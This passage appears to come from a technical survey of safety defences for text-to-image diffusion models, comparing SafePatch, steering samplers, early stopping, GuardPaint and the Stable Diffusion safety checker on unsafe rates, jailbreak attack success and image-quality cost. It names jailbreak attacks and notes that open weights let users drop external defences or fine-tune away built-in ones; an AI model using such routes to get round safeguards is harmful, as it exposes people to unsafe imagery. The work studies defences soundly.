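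This loss becomes a safety tax when a harmless request depends on a risky word. Zhao and colleagues tell VALOR's rewriting model never to use "zombie", "blood" or "drug", so the rewritten prompt for a zombie film poster, a blood donation campaign or a warning about drugs cannot name its subject. The instructions suggest metaphors and abstract symbols instead, which may suit a warning sign but not an illustration for a medical leaflet. Similarly, the step that adds an illustration style keeps users who asked for a photograph from getting one.

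DiSCO keeps all the user's words, but its suffix can contradict them. A prompt for "male character art" in the manner of the painter Bouguereau received a suffix that included "female portrait drawing". In other cases, the suffix added popular figures such as the Minions, which dominated the image. Zhang and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.84 to 0.92 between the original and extended prompts, and they interpret these scores as evidence that the suffix preserves the meaning. Such scores can stay high even when one added word reverses an important detail.

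## Experiments on a separate correction module: SafePatch

Meng and colleagues developed SafePatch, a module that corrects the model's noise predictions during image generation. It leaves the user's prompt unchanged, unlike prompt rewriting, which changes the request before generation begins.

Meng and colleagues published the work in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2026*. The published version adds Li Wang as an author but has the same abstract as the preprint, including the main result of 7% unsafe images on I2P. An earlier version of the preprint, which calls the module Safe-Control, includes results that the later version omits, and some of them considerably change the assessment of the module.

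### The argument for correcting a frozen model

Meng and colleagues consider damage from concept entanglement inevitable, so they freeze the base model and train a second network to supply corrections, rather than trying to separate unsafe concepts from harmless ones inside the model. The second network has to output a correction when unsafe content is forming and otherwise remain "silent", meaning it outputs almost nothing. It doesn't have to generate images by itself. They expect this to be much easier to learn than separating the concepts in the base model.

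A separate correction module avoids the tax in image quality only if it leaves harmless requests alone. A built-in defence that did the same would avoid the tax just as well, and SAGE comes close to this on TIFA. Keeping the module separate therefore reduces the tax only if it makes harmless requests easier to leave alone.

*Pristine Models* (2026) also argues that removing unsafe concepts causes collateral damage once they have become entangled with useful ones, but it proposes isolating them during pretraining. In a test on dog categories from ImageNet, this approach had a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the best rival, UCE. The approach requires control over pretraining, whereas SafePatch can be added to a finished model. *Pristine Models* also concedes that new restrictions may emerge after pretraining.

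### How the module attaches to the model

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion has an encoder, which turns the noisy latent into increasingly coarse grids of features, and a decoder, which builds the noise prediction from them. (These are separate from the autoencoder that converts latents into pixels.) SafePatch starts as a copy of the denoising network's encoder. Training changes the copy and leaves the original frozen. Meng and colleagues copy the encoder so that the module's features will be compatible with the base model's, and so that the module starts with what the base model has learned about how people and scenes look.

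The connections follow ControlNet, a design from *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) that lets a finished generator accept an extra input besides the prompt. For a block $F$ with frozen weights $\Theta$ and a trainable copy with weights $\Theta_c$, the output becomes

$$y_c=F(x;\Theta)+Z\big(F(x+Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big)$$

where $x$ is the block's usual input and $c$ the extra one. Each $Z$ is a zero convolution, a layer that multiplies the features at each location by a matrix and adds a constant. Both the matrix and the constant start at zero, so at first $y_c=F(x;\Theta)$ and the combined system behaves exactly like the base model.

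The layer can still learn from zero weights. In the simplest case, $Z(x)=wx+b$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to $x$, which is not zero, so the first update moves $w$ away from zero. Starting at zero therefore protects the base model's behaviour only at the beginning of training. Meng and colleagues train for 25,000 iterations by default, and after that nothing in the connections guarantees that their output will be small for a harmless prompt.

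SafePatch also receives a safety instruction, such as "Add clothes to the person", which a language model derives from a template. The instruction describes an action instead of naming a forbidden concept. The base model's frozen text encoder turns both the prompt and the instruction into vectors. A cross-attention layer then compares the instruction with each location in the noisy latent and produces a map that is strong where the instruction applies and weak elsewhere. The map is meant to let SafePatch change a person's body without changing the surroundings, such as a bed. In the first few steps, the latent is nearly pure noise, so it contains little information about where the instruction applies until the layout begins to appear.

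The corrected prediction is a sum:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_p)+S_\phi(z_t,t,c_p,q)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the frozen base model, $S_\phi$ the module, $c_p$ the encoded prompt and $q$ the safety instruction. The formula contains no switch or threshold, so for a harmless picture, such as one of a teapot, the module itself has to produce a value near zero at every location and every step.

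Classifier-free guidance could magnify whatever remains. The published formula leaves guidance out, and the effect depends on which of the two predictions the module corrects. If it corrects only the one made with the prompt, the sampler computes

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)+S_\phi-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

and $S_\phi$ enters the result multiplied by the guidance scale $s$, which is often 7.5. A small error on a harmless prompt would then have 7.5 times the effect. If the module corrects both predictions by the same amount, the multiplication cancels out.

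### Building matched pairs

Each training example consists of an unsafe prompt, a safety instruction and a safe picture, which should show everything the prompt asked for except the unsafe part. To build these examples, Meng and colleagues collected unsafe prompts from Lexica, a library of Stable Diffusion images. A language model wrote several safe versions of each prompt, changing only the offending phrases, and scored them for safety and for closeness to what the user wanted. The base model then generated several candidate pictures from the version with the highest score. Using the model that the module would later protect kept differences in style small.

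The candidates then had to pass three checks. Detectors such as NudeNet removed those with unsafe content. A vision-language model removed those that didn't show everything in the safe prompt. Finally, human reviewers compared each remaining image with the original unsafe prompt and kept it only if it was an ideal safe version of that request. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that all three checks make mistakes and that the manual review is subjective and hard to scale.

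The SafePatch paper describes the pairs as strictly aligned and concludes, too strongly, that any gap between the prediction and the target must come from safety alone. The safe picture is generated from a new prompt, so it can also differ in pose, framing or lighting from what the unsafe prompt would have produced. Random differences average out over thousands of examples, but the module can learn systematic ones. If the checks more often pass pictures in which people are small or far away, for instance, it will learn to make people smaller.

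### What the loss teaches

In training, a program adds noise $\epsilon$ to a safe picture $x^s$ to obtain $z_t$. The frozen model then predicts the noise from the unsafe prompt $p^u$, and the module has to supply what is missing:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{p^u})-S_\phi(z_t,t,c_{p^u},q)\rVert_2^2$$

A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the target, so the ideal module is

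$$S^*=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid z_t,p^u,q]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{p^u})$$

The safe pictures came from the base model itself, which drew them from a safe prompt $p^s$. The first term should therefore be close to the base model's own prediction for that prompt, which gives

$$S^*\approx\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{p^s})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{p^u})$$

This is only approximate, because guidance and the three checks alter the mix of pictures. Still, it shows that SafePatch learns roughly the change that rewriting the prompt would have made. Meng and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it suggests that SafePatch shares a limit with prompt rewriters. If the unsafe content is the core of a request, correcting it towards the safe version also loses the request's meaning. SafePatch has an advantage over rewriters because its correction also depends on the forming picture, so it can respond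 to nudity that the prompt never mentioned.

To teach the module to stay silent, Meng and colleagues added harmless captioned photographs from Flickr30k, a public collection. If these go through the same loss, the ideal correction for a harmless caption $p$ is

$$S^*=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid z_t,p]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_p)$$

which is the base model's average error on those photographs. For a perfect model of Flickr30k, this would be zero. Stable Diffusion learned from a much broader collection, so some error remains, and the module can lower its loss by pushing pictures slightly towards the look of Flickr30k.

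Meng and colleagues measured the safety tax on COCO, whose photographs, like those in Flickr30k, came from Flickr and show everyday scenes. The module may therefore have been trained on material much like the test. The fact that it leaves images of kitchens and dogs alone does not show that it would do the same with fantasy art, medical drawings or fashion photography, which Flickr30k hardly covers.

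With more training pairs, the module became safer and trained faster. With 1,000 pairs, it needed 50,000 iterations to come close to its best performance, and with 10,000 pairs it needed 25,000. Most of the gain came in the first 10,000 iterations. The experiment measured only safety, not how the number of pairs affects harmless pictures.

### Unsafe rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4

On I2P, SafePatch lowered the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 27% to 7%. The table compares it with the two strongest alternative methods in the experiment.

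| I2P category | No defence | SLD | SafeGen | SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Hate | 23% | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Violence | 32% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Shocking | 37% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Harassment | 20% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| All prompts | 27% | 12% | 11% | 7% |

SafePatch had the lowest rate overall, with its largest leads on shocking and violent content. SLD did better on hate, and SafeGen matched SafePatch on illegal activity.

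The paper's introduction describes the rival methods as remaining around 20%. That fits ESD (20%), Stable Diffusion's safety checker (21%) and InterpretDiffusion (18%), but the paper's own table gives 11% for SafeGen and 12% for SLD. SafePatch therefore leads its best rival by four percentage points, rather than the thirteen that the introduction implies. According to the earlier version of the preprint, SLD was run at its medium setting, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap further, with a greater loss of quality.

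Parts of the setup favoured SafePatch. I2P's prompts also come from Lexica, so the test prompts may closely resemble the training prompts, and the paper mentions no step to remove overlaps. NudeNet screened the training pictures and then helped score the results, so the module may have learned to pass that detector in particular. However, 7% may be close to the lowest rate these detectors can register, since they flagged 6% of ordinary COCO pictures in the AlignGuard experiments.

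Results on nudity were more even. Meng and colleagues used two sets of prompts. One combines the names of 50 countries with the word "body"; these prompts sound harmless but often produce nudes. The other, NSFW-200, contains 200 explicitly sexual prompts. The table shows how much detected nudity each defence removed, with the overall figures taken from the paper.

| Prompts | SLD, medium | ESD | SafeGen | SafePatch |
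|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and "body" | 62.8% | 91.7% | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| NSFW-200 | 29.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| Overall | 49% | 93% | 93% | 94% |

ESD and SafeGen both did better than SafePatch on NSFW-200, and the overall lead of one point is too small to matter. For nudity, a correction module was about as effective as changing the weights. Its safety advantage is that it covers more kinds of content.

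### Two modules behind one result

Meng and colleagues report that SafePatch has a CLIP score of 31.46 and an FID of 24.90 on COCO captions, both slightly better than the base model's 31.28 and 25.22. They conclude that SafePatch effectively eliminates the safety tax.

The earlier version of the preprint undermines this conclusion because it lists identical scores for a module that targets only nudity. It lists the multi-category module, the one that reached 7% on I2P, in a separate row with its own scores. The later version drops that row and calls both modules SafePatch. The next table shows the scores of both modules, with changes measured from the base model.

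| Defence | Unsafe rate on I2P | Change in CLIP score | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePatch, nudity only | | +0.18 | −0.32 |
| SafePatch, multi-category | 7% | −0.74 | +0.93 |
| SafeGen | 11% | −0.67 | +4.74 |
| SLD, medium | 12% | −1.36 | +7.53 |
| ESD | 20% | −0.87 | −0.64 |

The module that produced the low unsafe rate reduced the CLIP score about as much as SafeGen and ESD did. It raised FID much less than SafeGen or SLD did, so it offers the best combination of safety and quality in this comparison. But it has a safety tax, and the earlier version of the paper reports a moderate decline in image quality.

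The multi-category system combines several modules whose weights an operator can change. Meng and colleagues tested five combinations, from mild to strict, and image quality on harmless captions fell as the unsafe rate fell. At similar quality, SafePatch was consistently safer than SLD. External correction improved the trade-off in this experiment but did not remove it. Covering more kinds of content also raised the safety tax, as it did when Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE beyond nudity.

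Even for the nudity module, the gains over the base model are too small to interpret. The paper lists two CLIP scores for undefended Stable Diffusion 2.1, 31.47 in one table and 31.25 in another. This difference of 0.22 for the same model is larger than SafePatch's 0.18 gain over its base model. SafePatch also did not have the best score among the defences, contrary to the paper's text. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the paper counts as an external defence, had a marginally better CLIP score and a better FID (24.01). ESD also had a better FID (24.58).

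### Harmless pictures that the test did not cover

FID and the CLIP score are coarse measures, and Yousaf and colleagues found large losses of detail in models that scored well on both. Meng and colleagues did not use TIFA, GenEval or any set of harmless prompts close to unsafe content. Their evidence is therefore weakest for requests such as swimwear, boxing or classical sculpture, where a correction module is most likely to act by mistake.

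In the earlier version's test on I2P prompts, the nudity module removed 97.6% of the sensitive body parts that the detector had found in the base model's pictures, while the number of visible feet hardly changed. This suggests that the module is precise. But the list of sensitive parts includes male breasts, so the module also covers bare-chested men. Most policies allow pictures of shirtless swimmers and boxers, and the module might add clothes to them. This would be easy to test with prompts for such pictures.

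Meng and colleagues also use maps of the base model's attention to explain the absence of a safety tax. In one example, the word "lingerie" strongly affected exposed parts of the body. With SafePatch attached, the word's influence weakened and moved elsewhere, while "face" and "bedroom" kept affecting the right regions. This suggests that SafePatch can correct part of a picture without disturbing the rest. It doesn't show that the module stays inactive on harmless requests, because the module was supposed to act in this example. A weaker response to the word would also be a drawback for a shop that wants an acceptable catalogue photograph of lingerie.

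### Other base models and computing cost

Each base model needs its own SafePatch. Meng and colleagues trained one for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and another for SDXL.

| Base model | Unsafe rate, before | Unsafe rate, with SafePatch | CLIP score, before | CLIP score, with SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.82% | 1.54% | 31.25 | 31.32 |
| SDXL | 12.35% | 0.82% | 34.58 | 34.35 |

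These rates look much better than the 7% on version 1.4, but they probably cover only sexual content, although the table labels them as I2P results. In the main comparison, undefended Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an unsafe rate of 24% on all of I2P and 15% on the sexual prompts alone. The 15% figure is close to the 14.82% here. For SDXL, Lee and colleagues measured 31% on I2P, far above the 12.35% here. The transfer test includes no FID, and its small changes in CLIP score resemble those of the nudity module on version 1.4.

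The earlier version reports that the module works on six models, all with similar architectures. The paper calls the method model-agnostic, but that describes the general recipe better than the module. A new base model requires new safe pictures from that model, another round of checks and further training. (The researchers used two NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics cards.) Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux are harder to adapt to, because their transformers lack the down-sampling encoder that SafePatch copies. They would need a different design, which the paper does not test.

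SafePatch also adds computation to every request, harmless or not, because the copied encoder and the layer that processes the safety instruction run at each denoising step. Meng and colleagues write that this overhead may be prohibitive where speed or hardware is limited, but they do not report running times or memory use.

### Attack success rates

Meng and colleagues tested the multi-category module against two published attacks, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. The table shows the share of resulting pictures that the detectors flagged as unsafe.

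| Defence | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell, violence | Ring-A-Bell, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 96% | 81% |
| SLD | 3% | 70% | 82% |
| InterpretDiffusion | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| ESD | 36% | 86% | 21% |
| SafeGen | 57% | 91% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 9% | 24% | 6% |

SafePatch did best by a wide margin against Ring-A-Bell, although about a quarter of the violent attacks still succeeded. Against SneakyPrompt, SLD had a lower attack success rate than SafePatch (3% versus 9%), which contradicts the paper's statement that SafePatch markedly outperformed the competing defences. Meng and colleagues attribute SafePatch's 9% to false alarms by Q16, because they found no unsafe pictures when they inspected the results themselves. According to the paper's earlier version, their inspection also reduced SLD's rate to zero, so the two defences tied on this attack.

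### How external the module is

SafePatch is external in the sense that it leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a separate component. Its computation is much less separate, although the formula looks like a sum of two networks working side by side. A copy of the encoder produces grids of features, many of them coarser than the latent, and further layers have to turn these into a full noise prediction.

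In ControlNet, the frozen model's own decoder does this. *Text2Thermal* (2026), which uses ControlNet to generate thermal images, describes the wiring for Stable Diffusion. The trainable branch copies twelve encoder blocks and the middle block. Its features then enter the frozen decoder at the middle block and at the twelve skip connections, which carry features directly from the encoder to the decoder. Meng and colleagues likewise describe injecting SafePatch's outputs into the base model through zero convolutions. If the wiring is the same, the correction in their formula is really

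$$S_\phi=D(h+r)-D(h)$$

where $D$ is the frozen decoder, $h$ the features it normally receives and $r$ the features from the module.

The correction would then pass through the decoder whose representations Meng and colleagues consider entangled. Features that suppress nudity in a beach scene could also change how the decoder draws the beach. In that case, the bound on collateral damage that Wang and colleagues derived would apply to SafePatch too, even though its weights are stored in a separate file. The module also begins as a copy of the base model's encoder, so it starts training with whatever overlap that encoder has between nudity and bare skin.

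The separate module adds a network that can learn when to act. Its output can be large for a nude and tiny for a teapot, while the base model keeps its original weights for both. This is an advantage over an edit such as ESD's, but it depends on the module learning to be selective. SafePatch could lose it on any harmless prompt that resembles its unsafe training examples.

The distinction between internal and external defences is also partly a matter of labelling. Meng and colleagues define internal defences as those that intervene directly in the model's internal mechanisms, and they include guidance methods such as SLD. A module that injects its output into the frozen model at every step could fall under the same definition. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the base model unmodified and uses a separate component to check pictures as they form, yet it describes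 its method as intervening "inside the diffusion trajectory", which would describe SafePatch equally well.

### Who can remove the correction

The attack results rest on the assumption that users can only send prompts. This is realistic for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because its customers have no access to the weights or to the program that combines the two networks. Keeping the module separate also lets such a company attach SafePatch to a model already in service, change the weight of each category, or remove the module if it causes problems. The earlier version presents being able to add or remove the module at any time as an advantage.

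Anyone who has the weights of an openly released base model can run it without SafePatch, just as they can switch off Stable Diffusion's safety checker. If the defence is instead an edit to the weights, every copy of the edited file includes it. A developer who plans to publish a new model may accept some loss of quality from a built-in defence, since an external one would protect only the people who choose to use it.

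This advantage depends on keeping the unedited weights private. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been public since 2022, so a user who dislikes an edited version can download the original. Fine-tuning can also undo edits to the weights. *Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can weaken a model's built-in safety training as well as its content filters.

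## Experiments on steering, stopping or repairing an image from outside the model

SafePatch has to learn from its training pairs when a picture needs correction. Other methods base that decision on a separate model's estimate of how unsafe the picture is. If the estimate is made while the picture is forming, the system can stop generation, steer it away from unsafe content, or repaint part of the picture. Once the picture is finished, the system can still withhold it. Later checks use a clearer picture but leave less opportunity to change it.

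### Scoring a picture before it is finished

An ordinary image classifier can't assess a half-finished latent, which is mostly noise. But the latent is a known mixture of picture and noise, $z_t=a_tz_0+b_t\epsilon$, and the base model predicts the noise at every step. Solving for $z_0$ gives an estimate of the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{a_t}$$

For a flow-matching model with predicted velocity $v_\theta$, the estimate of the clean latent is $z_t-t\,v_\theta$. The autoencoder's decoder $D$ turns this estimate into a picture that an outside model can score. The picture is blurry at first, but in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) could recognise a celebrity by step 10 of 50.

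The gradient of the score shows which small change to the latent would make the picture look more unsafe. A steering method moves the latent in the opposite direction, then continues with the next step.

### Steering with CLIP: the SFW sampler

Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, used CLIP as the outside model. The operator describes the harmful content in words, such as "violence and nudity". The harmfulness $p_h$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for these words and its vector for the estimated picture. At each step, the SFW ("safe for work") sampler replaces the estimate with

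$$\tilde z_0=\begin{cases}\hat z_0-\gamma\,\nabla\log p_h(D(\hat z_0)) & \text{if } p_h\ge\eta\\ \hat z_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a strength $\gamma$ of 75 and a threshold $\eta$ of 0.23. The threshold is meant to protect harmless pictures. Below it, the sampler does exactly what it would have done without the defence, a safeguard that SLD lacks.

The version of the sampler that worked best against nudity used four concepts: "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" and "harmful". On I2P prompts for sexual content, violence and harassment, it lowered the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity from 15.9% to 5.3%. ESD lowered it to 4.0%. The sampler did much less about other unsafe content. Q16 flagged 30.8% of the undefended model's pictures and 27.9% of those made with the sampler. With another version, which used the concepts from Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, Q16 flagged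 35.9%. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suspect that the steering made some pictures worse and therefore more disturbing.

On 500 harmless COCO prompts, the four-concept version lowered the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture from 0.320 to 0.317. It also lowered the pictures' beauty score, a model's prediction of how people would rate them, from 5.08 to 5.00. On I2P prompts, where the sampler intervened more, the beauty score fell from 5.09 to 4.69. A version with the single concept "violence and nudity" barely affected COCO pictures (similarity 0.319, beauty 5.07) but left nudity in 8.5% of the I2P pictures.

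### Correcting the prompt's vectors instead of the latent

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also score the estimated picture, but they use the gradient to change the vectors $c$ that encode the prompt:

$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g\big(D(\hat z_0(z_t,c))\big)$$

The function $g$ is higher for safer pictures, and $\rho$ sets the strength. For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, $g$ is minus the CLIP similarity between the picture and a text about violence.

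The researchers call this Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), and they compared it with SDG, a version that corrects the latent. The damage from steering depended heavily on what the method corrected. On COCO captions, undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 23.22 and a CLIP score of 31.96. SDG worsened these to 26.90 and 29.97, while STG improved FID to 22.00 and lowered the CLIP score only to 31.14.

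A plausible reason is that the denoising network still produces the kind of picture it has learned after the prompt's vectors are changed. Pushing the latent can produce pictures unlike any in the training data, especially if the outside score is imperfect. Na and colleagues tested both methods on a two-dimensional toy problem with a known right answer, using a safety function that ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape. SDG's samples deviated more from the correct distribution than STG's did.

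STG's 0.82 drop in CLIP score is still large for captions that rarely involve nudity. If STG had corrected images for only 6% of the captions, their scores would have had to fall by almost 14 points on average. It therefore probably made small, unnecessary corrections to many harmless images.

The experiments on violence show how this loss depends on the threshold for intervening. A lower threshold makes STG intervene more often. The table gives the share of pictures from adversarial prompts that GPT-4o judged safe, and the CLIP score on harmless COCO captions.

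| Threshold | Flux: safe | Flux: CLIP | SD 3: safe | SD 3: CLIP | SDXL: safe | SDXL: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11% | 32.67 | 12% | 33.44 | 4% | 33.80 |
| 0.20 | 28% | 32.67 | 42% | 33.42 | 25% | 33.78 |
| 0.18 | 53% | 32.60 | 54% | 33.33 | 50% | 33.66 |
| 0.16 | 70% | 32.00 | 68% | 32.93 | 77% | 33.02 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.18 improved safety with almost no loss in CLIP score on harmless captions. The last step, from 0.18 to 0.16, added 14 to 27 percentage points of safety but lowered the CLIP score by 0.4 to 0.6 points, presumably because many ordinary pictures have a similarity to the violence text between those two values.

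STG also needs much more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the denoising network. Peak use on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 8.2 to 45.4 gigabytes, or to 22.8 at half precision. At full precision, generating four pictures took between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds, depending on the setting, up from 15.8. On adversarial prompts for nudity, the fastest setting raised the share of pictures without detected nudity from 8% to 79%, and the slowest raised it to 92%. The SFW sampler corrects the estimate directly, so it does not need a gradient through the denoising network.

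### Energy steering with a vision-language model

CLIP similarity to an unsafe phrase is hard to interpret on its own, since some pictures score fairly high against almost any text. Tan and colleagues therefore compare two lists. One has 17 words related to nudity, and the other has the names of 100 ordinary things, such as "apple" and "bed". Let $v$ be CLIP's vector for the estimated picture, $u_m$ the vectors for the $M$ unsafe words and $h_n$ those for the $N$ harmless ones. The score is

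$$\ell=\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}e^{v\cdot u_m/\kappa}-\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}e^{v\cdot h_n/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. The exponentials let the best match in each list dominate. A positive $\ell$ means that the unsafe words fit the picture better, and only then does the sampler add some fresh noise and subtract a multiple of $\nabla\ell$ from the latent. Operators can extend the method to a new concept by adding words to the first list.

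In a second version, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters answers the question "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" The score $\ell$ is then the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no".

The next table shows the results of the steering methods on nudity. The SFW sampler's unsafe rates come from I2P prompts, STG's from one set of adversarial prompts, and energy steering's from the average of four such sets, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

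| Method | Base model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Change in CLIP score on COCO | Change in FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFW sampler, four concepts | Stable Diffusion | 16% | 5% | −0.3 | |
| STG | SD 1.4 | 92% | 8% to 21% | −0.82 | −1.22 |
| Energy steering, CLIP | SD 1.4 | 83% | 14% | 0.00 | +0.23 |
| Energy steering, vision-language model | SD 1.4 | 83% | 8% | −0.30 | +0.61 |
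| Energy steering, CLIP | SD 3 | 63% | 19% | −0.75 | +27.22 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, energy steering removed most of the nudity with almost no loss on either benchmark. This is some of the best evidence that an outside model can correct risky pictures and leave ordinary ones alone. But on Stable Diffusion 3, FID almost doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues call this "slightly degraded", which is an understatement. They also noticed that steering sometimes adds a fine texture to pictures. FID is sensitive to texture, so the added texture may explain the rise, but only if the sampler was steering many harmless pictures.

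On Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating an image took 4.01 seconds without a defense, 6.70 seconds with CLIP and 10.32 seconds with the vision-language model.

These safety figures for nudity depend on NudeNet, which STG also uses for steering. *ASCG* (2026) points out two problems with such automatic checks. Nudity detectors can mistake swimwear or sports clothing for harmful content, so a defence can score better by suppressing too much. Classifiers based on CLIP-type vectors can give a low risk score to a picture that has collapsed into blur or noise.

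### Stopping generation early

A system can also end generation as soon as a request looks unsafe and save the remaining computation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a system called CSTI that does this without estimating the finished picture. Classifier-free guidance already runs the denoising network with and without the prompt at every step. CSTI records how the activations $H_t$ in one middle layer differ between the two runs:

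$$D_t=H_t^{\text{prompt}}-H_t^{\text{no prompt}}$$

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, CSTI computes the mean and root mean square of $D_t$ for each channel of the layer, and a linear classifier turns the results into a risk score. The researchers fitted one classifier for each generator and kind of unsafe content, using 144 unsafe examples, 256 harmless ones and no attack prompts. CSTI is only partly external, since its features come from the base model.

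Another 200 harmless prompts determine when to stop. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the new request, CSTI ends generation when

$$\frac{1+k}{201}\le 0.075$$

which means when $k$ is 14 or less. This rule keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 7.5%, provided that future harmless requests resemble the 200. In the tests, the average rate was 4.2%. But versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 had average rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. These exceed the limit, which suggests that even the researchers' own test prompts differed from the calibration prompts. An operator whose users write different kinds of prompts could see similar errors.

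To compare CSTI with other detectors, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 300 harmless prompts. CSTI then detected 92.4% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 95.8% on Z-Image, its lowest and highest rates across models. Its weakest result was 78.4%, on one set of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompt filter GuardT2I detected only about 40%, which suggests that its much better detection in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues depended on a much higher false-alarm rate.

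Li and colleagues also tested 1,600 harmless prompts from OVERT-mini, a benchmark of requests that resemble unsafe ones.

| Detector | False alarms, SD 1.4 | False alarms, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |

CSTI did well here, but the researchers had first adapted it to 200 prompts from the same benchmark. The comparison doesn't include detection rates for the adapted version, so it doesn't show whether CSTI still caught as many unsafe requests as before.

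Stopping at step 15 cut the time for a stopped request by between 61% and 72%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 2.67 to 0.79 seconds. Accepted requests continue as before. Users whose requests are stopped receive no image. CSTI is designed to catch risky prompts whether or not the attack would have succeeded, so some of these users would otherwise have received a safe image.

### Repairing part of the picture

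GuardPaint, by Dhoot and colleagues, tries to replace only the unsafe part of a picture. It waits until late in generation, because coherent shapes typically appear only after 70% to 80% of the process. In the recommended setting, it checks the last two steps as follows:

1. The decoder turns the latent into a picture, and a network called the auditor classifies it as safe, nudity or violence. If the auditor finds nothing unsafe, generation continues unchanged.
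2. Otherwise, the auditor's risk map marks the riskiest 15% of positions as the region to repaint.
3. A separate image model, trained to fill masked regions with safe content, proposes five repairs.
4. The auditor scores each repair, and a program puts the best one back into the latent.

The score of repair $i$ is

$$u_i=\max(0,\,S_i-S_0-0.01)\cdot\mathbf{1}[P_i\ge\tau_P]\cdot\mathbf{1}[F_i\ge\tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

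Here $S_i$ is the safety of the repaired picture and $S_0$ that of the original. The next two factors are 1 if visual quality $P_i$ and faithfulness to the prompt $F_i$, respectively, reach their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. The last factor, $B_i$, reflects how strongly the repair suppresses the unsafe content.

If no repair has a positive score, GuardPaint keeps the original. This prevents bad edits but lets an unsafe picture through whenever all five repairs fail. In a small test with ten adversarial prompts, GuardPaint accepted a repair after 83% of alarms on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 63% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so an operator would still need a final check.

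GuardPaint lowered the attack success rate in every combination of model and attack, but by very different amounts.

| Base model | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| Flux | MMA | 4.25% | 2.44% |
| Flux | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |

The paper describes the result for SDXL as near zero, although three quarters of the successful attacks remained. The figures without the defence come from an earlier benchmark, so differences in setup could account for part of the change. Those figures are also very low, whereas Meng and colleagues measured a success rate of 55% for SneakyPrompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

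Two automatic scores for how well images match their prompts stayed within 0.05 of the undefended model's. The effect on harmless requests depends mainly on the auditor, which correctly classified 97% of the safe images in its test set but only 78% of those with nudity. A vision-language model labelled the data, and the researchers left out borderline images, so the false alarm rate for images of bikinis or underwear could be well above 3%.

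The paper's labelling policy counts classical art with nudity as safe, yet one of the images that GuardPaint repaired came from an adversarial prompt for an oil painting of a nude Greek marble sculpture. Dhoot and colleagues warn that the risk map is less reliable on highly stylised art, so the repair may cover the wrong region. The repainting model is always based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even when a stronger model such as Flux generates the rest of the image.

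For a harmless picture that raises no alarm, the auditor runs only once at each checked step. After an alarm, five proposed repairs take 7 to 8 seconds per checked step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 20 seconds on Flux.

### Checking the finished picture

A checker needs no access to the generation process. Stable Diffusion's safety checker has no official documentation, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed its workings from the code. The checker converts the finished picture into a CLIP vector $v$ and compares it with 17 fixed vectors $c_k$, each of which represents an unsafe concept. It flags the picture if

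$$\cos(v,c_k)>\tau_k-\delta\quad\text{for any } k$$

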